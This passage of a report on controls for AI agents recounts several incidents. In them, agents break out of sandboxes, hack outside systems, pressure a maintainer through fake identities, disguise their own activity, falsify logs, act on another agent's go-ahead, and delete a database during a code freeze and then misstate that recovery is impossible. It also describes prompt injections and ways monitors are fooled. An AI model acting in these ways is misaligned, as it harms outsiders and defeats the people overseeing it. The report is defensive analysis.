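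Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates:

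| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in technical standards. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then, so companies still lack a finished EU standard for the details of logging.

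Article 12 itself does not mention tamper protection or independent records. A company might therefore comply with it and still be unable to prove to an outsider what its agent did.

A refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, although an agent that screened job applicants would fall within them. The retailer therefore has to choose how long to keep its refund log, within the limits of data protection law. Keeping the log for six months would give it time to notice reports of broken parcels coming from the same address every few weeks. For that purpose it needs only each refund's address, date, amount and reason, so it could delete the full emails sooner.

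## Which controls failed and which held in real incidents?

In the best-documented incidents, the preventive control that mattered was usually missing, switched off or written only as an instruction to the model, and people or systems outside the agent limited the harm. Three of the six cases here come from cybersecurity tests that came to light in 2026. In such tests, organisations disable some safeguards to measure what a model can do. The other three come from commercial products in 2025. The questions for each case are what access the agent had, which preventive control was absent or failed, what revealed the problem and how soon, and what limited the harm.

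### The AI Security Institute's cyber test

In July 2026, AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

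A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need such an instruction.

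In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself, and an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

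The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The maintainer did much better than the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment, who let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the maintainer was in a very different situation, examining an unsolicited change from strangers to a familiar project.

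### Would a written rule have stopped it?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. They resumed the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

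The instruction helped, but a 12% failure rate is high for an attack on a real person. An operator would normally put a rule like this in the agent's instructions rather than in a summary, so the rate in practice could differ. A firewall that blocked the code-hosting site would have stopped the attack on the project in all 25 samples.

The replays also suggest a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did consider whether its targets were real, it often concluded on poor grounds that they were simulated. For example, it inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would classify the attack as permitted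 because its target was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

AISI paused its highest-risk tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its tests. In a later summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

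### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

AISI had chosen to allow internet access, but OpenAI had tried to prevent it. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access beyond a controlled internal service for installing software packages. This isolation failed, and the agents then searched elsewhere for solutions to the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

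The chronology comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages through the internal service and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity, but its significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
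| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | An alert sounded; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
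| 16 July | Were active inside OpenAI's networks | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping runs and, a day later, to connect them to the break-in |

Detection worked on 27 June, but the response failed. Responders correctly traced the activity to the ExploitGym run but let the run continue. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face break-in came 22 days later. Stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in, since other agents had learned similar behaviour in training, but it would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face began.

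OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules make pausing the default when the person on call is unsure, which might have changed the decision on 27 June.

The repairs of early July were an unusually direct test of a corrective control. OpenAI removed the credentials the agents had misused and closed the weaknesses it knew about, but agents could still look for new ones, and they were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. Clean-up was also incomplete. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a model in a separate test run later found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind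 and used it to create a new administrator credential.

### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI ran the tests without its usual classifiers, system prompts, Auto-review or monitoring of the models' reasoning. It later tested some of these safeguards. Models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when run with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Auto-review flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident.

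These results are encouraging, but they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July. For its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its reasoning monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If it tested this improved monitor on those events, the monitor had an advantage it would not have against a new attack.

Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One paused, but another agent posted "GO" on the shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Others refused to take part but could not stop the rest. A safeguard that relies on each agent's judgement can fail when a few agents judge differently. Permission for a risky action therefore needs to come from a person through a channel that agents cannot write to.

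The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In AISI's test, too, a faulty prompt sometimes led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. A support agent may face a milder version of this problem when it cannot resolve a ticket. Giving it an easy way to pass the ticket to an employee could reduce the pressure to find an improper solution, at very little cost.

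### What happened at Hugging Face

At Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on a server that processes users' uploads, and credentials taken from that server gave access to other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents executed code on 41 upload-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's preventive controls failed twice, first by letting the dataset run code and then by letting a compromised server give access to other systems.

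Hugging Face's detective controls worked better. The company used an LLM to sort security signals from routine noise, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face published its account three days before OpenAI's alert, so it discovered the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents.

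The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that alerts previously took longer to reach someone.

The investigators used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with a model should test it on a realistic attack log beforehand.

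### A test that was online by mistake

In a third set of cases, a configuration error gave the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection. As in the other tests, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

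To detect this failure, a program inside the environment can try to contact an outside address before each test, with the test starting only if the attempt fails. The same check applies to the retailer's egress limit, which could stop working after a routine software update without anyone noticing.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that set, about seven months after it happened in January. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

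The records made it possible to find these incidents and notify the affected parties, but did not prevent them. The first search also shows how an organisation can underestimate its own incidents. It covered only the tests in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, but access was possible in other tests too.

### Three cases from commercial products

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only a text instruction to the model, and the agent still had the access it needed to change the database.

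Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent. It told him a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Rollback held as a corrective control, although he might not have used it if he had believed the agent. Information about whether an action can be reversed should come from the database or its documentation, not from the agent that caused the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would keep an agent's experiments away from real records.

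The same month, an attacker inserted a malicious instruction into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. In its security bulletin, AWS attributed the breach to an access token with excessive permissions in the system that built the extension. AWS released the altered version on 17 July, and outside researchers alerted the company on 23 July. AWS said a syntax error kept the malicious code from running.

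Prevention failed in the supplier's release process, before any user's agent had started. No AWS control stopped the code from running. Limiting the assistant to narrow cloud permissions would have given a user some protection even if the attacker had not made a mistake.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email, files and chats. Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions and obtain private data when the user later asked Copilot a related question. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft's injection filter failed to stop the email, and its restrictions on outside links and images had gaps. Copilot therefore had all three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

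Testing by an outside firm, Aim Security, revealed the EchoLeak flaw before any known harm occurred. Aim reported it in January 2025, Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is evidence that these defences could fail together, but not that any attacker used the flaw.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

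One incident can disprove a claim that a control always works. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and considered it secure, but the agents got out. Incidents can also show where a sequence of controls broke, as with the alert of 27 June. Incidents are much weaker evidence that a control works, because something else may have prevented the harm. In AISI's test, the malicious code did not spread because one maintainer refused it, but another might have accepted it.

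Attacks that a control prevents are rarely reported publicly. When a payment service refuses a fraudulent $900 refund, the only trace may be a line in a log, but a theft of $900 leads to an investigation. A collection of incidents will therefore contain many failed preventive controls and few successful ones, even if prevention works nearly every time. It will also make detection look better than it is, because undetected incidents aren't reported.

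Most reports also omit the denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. AISI did give one, but its rate of 10 runs in 122 cannot be applied to ordinary agents, because the tasks were very hard, the safeguards were off and internet access was open. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Even if the 44 runs without unsanctioned actions had been independent and equally risky, they would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

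Published cases also come disproportionately from organizations that are equipped to document incidents and have reason to disclose them. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have security teams, keep detailed transcripts and face public pressure to disclose what happens in their tests. A small retailer whose agent overpaid refunds for a month would have little reason to publish an account and might not have the records to write one. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the 2026 cases about powerful agents on difficult cyber tasks, but little about how often support agents pay the wrong customer.

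The organization responsible for an incident often supplies the explanation, and its account may change. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the alert of 27 June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the events leading to the break-in had begun in May. The technical report of 26 August described the alert and the decision not to stop the run. OpenAI may not have been hiding anything in July, since its investigation had barely begun. But a reader who relied on the first statement would have known that isolation failed without knowing that OpenAI had also failed to respond to the alert.

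Accounts from different parties provide a partial check. Hugging Face could describe the damage to its systems but not the source of the attack, which OpenAI could identify. AISI and Anthropic analysed the Mythos 5 transcripts separately but discussed their findings with each other. METR, an independent evaluator, also had access to those transcripts. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the OpenAI case. No comparable outside investigation supports AWS's explanation of why the code in Amazon Q did not run.

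### The six cases compared

| Case | Access the agent had | Preventive control absent or failed | What revealed it, and when | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber test, 2026 | Open internet; no access to AISI's own systems | No egress limits; classifiers off; no written limits on contacting outsiders | General security monitoring, up to three days after the first action | A maintainer's refusal; shutdown within an hour of the alert |
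| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | A sandbox and an internal software service | Isolation failed; production safeguards off; Hugging Face's upload processing ran hostile code | Hugging Face's monitoring within days of the break-in; OpenAI's decisive alert 11 days after the agents regained internet access | Hugging Face's containment; later shutdown by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Internet access that nobody had intended | Misconfigured isolation; cyber safeguards off | Searches of old transcripts, about seven months later in one case | No live control identified; Anthropic notified the affected parties afterwards |
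| Replit, 2025 | Permission to change a live database | A code freeze that existed only as an instruction | The user, during the same project | Rollback |
| Amazon Q extension, 2025 | The user's files and cloud tools | Excessive permissions in the supplier's build system | Outside researchers, six days after release | A syntax error, according to AWS |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | The user's email, files and chats | Injection filter and limits on outside content | Outside researchers, before any known attack | A fix on Microsoft's servers |

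## How do the kinds of control compare, and in what order should they be relied on?

When a harmful action would be expensive and hard to reverse, an organisation should usually rely first on limits that software enforces outside the model, with monitors, approvers and logs as backup. Only a few small experiments have tested several kinds of control side by side. Most support this order, but one found that fixed checks had almost no effect. For some risks, such as a customer who lies about a broken parcel, the order reverses.

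### Four controls in one experiment

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Hardik Goel of Microsoft tested four simple controls on an agent built with GPT-5.1. The agent could read files, write files, run operating-system commands, make web requests and start a pipeline, an automated sequence that tests and releases software. Each of the four scenarios represents a risk from Goel's taxonomy:

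- Capability–intent mismatch means that an agent has more powerful tools than its job requires. The agent could run system commands in a task that needed only reading and writing files.
- In the prompt injection scenario, files in a code repository contained an attacker's instructions.
- In the ambient authority leakage scenario, the agent could read secrets stored in the settings of its environment.
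- Composition risk comes from steps that are harmless separately but cause harm together. Here, pipeline scripts sent secrets out.

The experiment did not cover the taxonomy's other two categories: secrets that leak indirectly, for example through error messages, and lasting changes to files or settings that cause harm later.

Goel ran each scenario ten times without a control and ten times with one, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret or using a privileged tool it did not need.

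| Scenario | Control | Unsafe runs, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | Tool allowlist | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36 seconds |
| Prompt injection | Content filter | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,219 seconds |
| Ambient authority leakage | Removal of secrets from the environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +23 seconds |
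| Composition | Policy check on pipeline scripts | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −208 seconds |

The content filter was the least effective control. It was also by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed text. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

Ten runs is a small sample, so seeing no unsafe runs is consistent with a true unsafe rate of up to about 26%. The filter's improvement from nine unsafe runs to five could be luck, since a difference at least that large would occur about 14% of the time if the filter did nothing. With the allowlist, the agent completed its task in only one fewer run. The results for the allowlist and the removed secrets are still believable, because an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have or leak a secret that isn't there.

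A bigger limitation is that Goel tried each control only on the scenario it was meant for. Removing the secrets, for example, might have prevented many of the leaks in the injection scenario. All four controls were preventive, and the experiment did not include a monitor, a human approver or a log, so it cannot show whether the retailer should rely on access restriction before monitoring. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and warns that production agents may need broader authority than the test agent.

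Goel also rated six strategies. "Autonomy" here means how freely the agent can still work.

| Strategy | Security | Autonomy | Usability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Sandboxing | High | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Policy checks on tool access | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Output filtering | Low to medium | High | Medium | Low |
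| Input validation | Low to medium | High | High | Low |
| Narrow credentials | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are Goel's judgement, and two of them fit poorly with test results. Goel rates the delay from input validation as low, but the content filter was the slowest control in Goel's experiment. Goel rates the security of human approval as high, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 14% of dangerous commands. A high rating is more plausible for an approver who sees a few well-documented requests a day. Goel doesn't rate monitoring and logging, but recommends logging every tool call for later investigation.

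### Other side-by-side tests

Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested four kinds of off-the-shelf control on coding agents. One of the controls scans "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. Gore ran 23 tests on Claude Code and Codex, with and without the controls, scoring a pass as one point and a partial success as half a point. Gore then built the three more successful kinds into SHarD, a harness based on the open-source harness Pi. A harness is all the software around an agent's model.

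| Control | Tests | Claude Code, without → with | Codex, without → with | Pi → SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 9 | 67% → 67% | 61% → 61% | Not included |
| Skill scanner | 6 | 58% → 100% | 17% → 75% | 58% → 100% |
| Tool restriction | 2 | 50% → 100% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 100% |
| Operating-system sandbox | 6 | 58% → 100% | 50% → 83% | 67% → 100% |

The content filter reacted in only one of its nine tests. It also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attempted injection and stopped it from working. Because controls can interfere with each other, the retailer should test them together as well as separately.

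These scores are not a ranking of the controls, because each category had different tests and Gore wanted to know only whether a control worked at a basic level. A perfect score on two simple tests is little evidence that a control would stop a determined attacker.

Gore asked the agent in the unmodified Pi harness to connect to a malicious tool server, which Pi did not support. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A filter for hostile text might not have caught this, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that kept the agent out of other programs' folders would have stopped it, even though nobody had foreseen the behaviour.

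*MAS-Guard* (2026) found much less benefit from fixed rules in multi-agent systems. Checks on the routing and format of messages and on agents' capabilities, used alone, reduced attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%. With guards on the individual agents, the rate was 7.8%, and adding checks on what the messages were about lowered it to 5.1%. A fixed rule works well only if it forbids the harmful action itself. In one case, a guard permitted a request that expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records. A database rule allowing access to only one student's records would stop that, but a check on the message's format would not.

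Attack success rates can also hide which control stopped an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates attacks that the model refuses or abandons from those that it carries out but the surrounding software blocks. Both count as failed attacks. A retailer that changes models keeps the software's protection but may lose the old model's tendency to refuse or abandon attacks.

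### A simple model of the loss

A short formula shows how prevention and detection combine:

expected loss = *N*(1 − *p*)[*d*·*l* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

*N* is the number of attempted attacks, and *p* is the share that preventive controls stop. *d* is the share of the remaining attacks that somebody detects in time to limit the harm. Each remaining attack costs *l* if somebody detects it in time and *L* if not. The table uses invented figures of *N* = 100, *L* = $50,000 and *l* = $5,000.

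| Controls | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Prevention alone, *p* = 0.9 | 100 × 0.1 × $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Detection alone, *d* = 0.9 | 100 × (0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $50,000) | $950,000 |
| Both | 100 × 0.1 × $9,500 | $95,000 |
| Both, but *d* = 0.5 for attacks that pass prevention | 100 × 0.1 × $27,500 | $275,000 |
| Both, but the harm is irreversible (*l* = *L*) | 100 × 0.1 × $50,000 | $500,000 |
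| Only an access limit that reduces *L* to $5,000 | 100 × $5,000 | $500,000 |
| The same limit, with *p* = 0.9 | 100 × 0.1 × $5,000 | $50,000 |

If prevention and detection each work 90% of the time, prevention does better because a detected attack still costs $5,000. Detection alone would have to catch every attack in time to match 90% prevention. A monitor is still worth having behind the preventive control. It saves another $405,000 if it catches 90% of the attacks that reach it, and $225,000 if it catches half.

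If the harm is irreversible, detection can help only by reducing *N*, when somebody stops the agent before the next attempt.

Access restriction can raise *p* by blocking some attacks entirely and lower *L* by limiting the damage from the others. In the example, reducing the full loss to $5,000 is worth as much as preventing 90% of attacks.

The formula leaves out the cost of the controls, including the value of the legitimate work they block. If prevention cost $450,000 more than detection, the two would be equally good when each is used alone. If a retailer's restrictions stopped most genuine refunds, it might reasonably use a monitor instead for small refunds.

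Real inputs are also hard to get. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, object that earlier methods for minimising expected loss ignore dependencies between controls and rely on probabilities that organisations are unlikely to know. The retailer can still use the formula to see which facts matter most. It may not know how often a monitor would catch a data leak, but it knows that it can't take back a leaked record.

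### Controls that fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that multiplying the miss rates of layered defences, which people often do to justify them, is valid only if the layers fail independently. If they do, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. If the same attacks defeat both, they would together miss 10%, and the second layer would add nothing.

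Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a good defence should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that searched an action's text for known patterns. The other layers were LLM judges that read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair | Miss rates separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
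| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge helped much less than its individual accuracy suggested, and using judges from different companies helped little. Improving one layer also did not always improve the whole defence. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but each harmful action they newly caught was already caught by at least one judge in every group of three.

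Yang found no significant link between the errors of rules and judges, but the data could not rule one out, so these results do not prove that the two fail independently. The tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the defences, and someone who knew the rules' patterns could word an action to avoid them. A spending limit does not have this weakness, because rewording a request does not change its amount. The original rules also missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover.

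In the loss formula, *d* therefore has to be estimated from attacks that have already passed the preventive controls, which may be the hardest to recognise. For the retailer, an injection filter and an action monitor that both use an LLM to read the customer's email could easily make the same mistake. A monitor that compares the refund with the order history has a better chance of catching what the filter missed.

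### The case for restriction first

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for relying on restriction first, advising developers to "design for containment at the environment layer first" and then to influence the model's behaviour. Training, instructions and classifiers make harmful actions less likely, but a boundary in the environment can make them impossible.

Anthropic's main example comes from a security exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking set of instructions, one of which was to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that looked for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A limit on outgoing traffic, or a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, would have stopped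 the theft.

Restriction can also make other controls less of a burden. After Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, users received 84% fewer permission requests.

Two surveys of agent security support similar priorities. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls least privilege the foundational principle for defending an agent's use of tools. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) calls sandboxing the first line of defence. Both also recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and neither presents any single control as sufficient.

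Products do not always follow this advice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. The research favoured fixed enforcement, but the commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

Restrictions have gaps too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The restriction didn't block the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks which account a request uses as well as its destination.

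Isolation can also weaken detection. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so customers' security software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The case for monitoring first

Some AI companies rely heavily on monitoring for the agents they use internally. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe sandboxes and permission limits for these agents as a "backstop when monitoring fails". They want independent evaluators to examine both kinds of control, and they do not argue that monitoring is better. They report that Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents, while OpenAI said its monitoring covered all but 0.1% of internal agent traffic. OpenAI also requires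 isolation wherever it runs untrusted code, so it does not always rely on monitoring first.

The best argument for this order is that nobody can list in advance what a research agent will need. It may write code, run experiments and help train other models in the same week. Narrow permissions would keep interrupting its work, and permissions broad enough to avoid this would restrict little. A monitor can assess actions in context, including combinations that no rule covers.

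Unlike the retailer, AI companies also employ security staff, control their models and can read the models' reasoning. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that monitors with access to an agent's reasoning caught 80% of harmful behaviour on average, compared with 52% without it. There may also be few enough serious alerts for people to review. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity level.

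OpenAI also said that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Outside tests have found further weaknesses. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitors and found that simple tricks reliably fooled them, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. Some agents' activity had no monitoring. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in and found that agents had falsified the record of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. That after-the-fact review took six days on site and about $400,000 of computing.

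METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under all the existing safeguards, which combined monitoring and restriction. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

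### Which conditions favour each order?

Reversibility matters most in choosing between restriction and monitoring, since detection cannot undo permanent harm. The case for restriction is also stronger when harm happens quickly and the task is predictable. The support agent meets both conditions because it can issue a refund in seconds and needs only a few functions. The case for monitoring is stronger when the task changes constantly, harm builds up slowly and skilled people can respond at any hour.

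The choice of controls also depends on who supervises the agent. Anthropic advises matching the strength of isolation to users' ability to supervise the agent. Programmers can often judge a command that an office worker would not understand. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners combine limits set in advance, live supervision and later review, depending on the risk, the task's importance, their trust in the agent and time pressure.

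The same agent can also need a different order of controls for different actions. A research agent might edit experimental code freely under a monitor, while a fixed boundary blocks it from the company's payment system. Much of the disagreement about which control should come first disappears when an organisation chooses an order for each risk rather than for the whole agent.

### Controls for the support agent

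The table applies this reasoning to the retailer. It assumes that the mail server verifies senders' addresses and that the retailer can tolerate losing up to $1,000 a day to fraudulent refunds.

| Risk | Primary control | Secondary controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email triggers refunds | Limits outside the model: $50 per refund, one automatic refund per order, $1,000 a day | Action monitor, refund log, revocation of the key | The limits work however the email misleads the model |
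| The agent refunds the wrong amount | Ordinary code takes the amount from the recorded charge | $50 limit, later correction | The retailer already has the correct figure |
| A customer falsely reports a broken parcel | Review of claims from each address over several months | Refund limits, an employee's decision on claims above $50 | No fixed rule separates a false report from an honest one |
| A customer's record reaches a stranger | Lookups return only the sender's record, and replies go only to the sender | Egress limit, alerts on unusual lookups | The retailer cannot recall the information |
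| An attacker plants a false refund policy in memory | Only employees can write policies | Log of changes, saved versions | A false policy can read exactly like a true one |
| An attacker compromises the scheduling component | The component has its own credential, which cannot issue refunds or read accounts | Version checks, network records, revocation | The credential limits what the attacker gains |
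| The agent promises something the retailer never agreed to | Fixed wording for statements about refunds | Monitor on replies, sample review | Limits on tools do not control what the agent writes |
| Nobody can trace an action | A log that the agent cannot alter | Comparison with the payment service's and mail server's records | The harm is the missing record |

For refunds triggered by a hostile email, the limits are primary because they keep the loss within the retailer's tolerance even if the model, the monitor and the night staff all fail. The one-refund rule would have cut the loss on the $900 television to $50. The monitor is still needed because the daily total resets every night, so a fraudster with many accounts could take another $1,000 the next day.

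The retailer can also use the limits to alert an employee whenever the agent requests a $900 automatic refund or reaches the daily total. Honest customers should rarely cause either, so this should produce far fewer false alarms than a monitor that judges every email. If an alert arrives at night and nobody responds, the loss still stops at $1,000.

A detective control is primary for false reports of broken parcels because the loss grows slowly. One false $40 claim every three weeks costs the retailer about $350 in six months, which leaves time to notice a pattern. Refusing all such claims would prevent the fraud but also penalise every honest customer with a broken parcel. The refund limits are a backup in case many fraudsters try this at once.

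Human approval is needed only for refunds above $50. The agent's key cannot issue these, so an employee has to check the order and issue the refund with a separate credential.

The retailer should test each secondary control on cases that the primary control would let through. For example, it should measure how often a monitor recognises a fraudulent $40 refund on a real order, to the card that paid for it. The monitor may recognise nearly every fraudulent $900 refund, but the payment service already refuses those.
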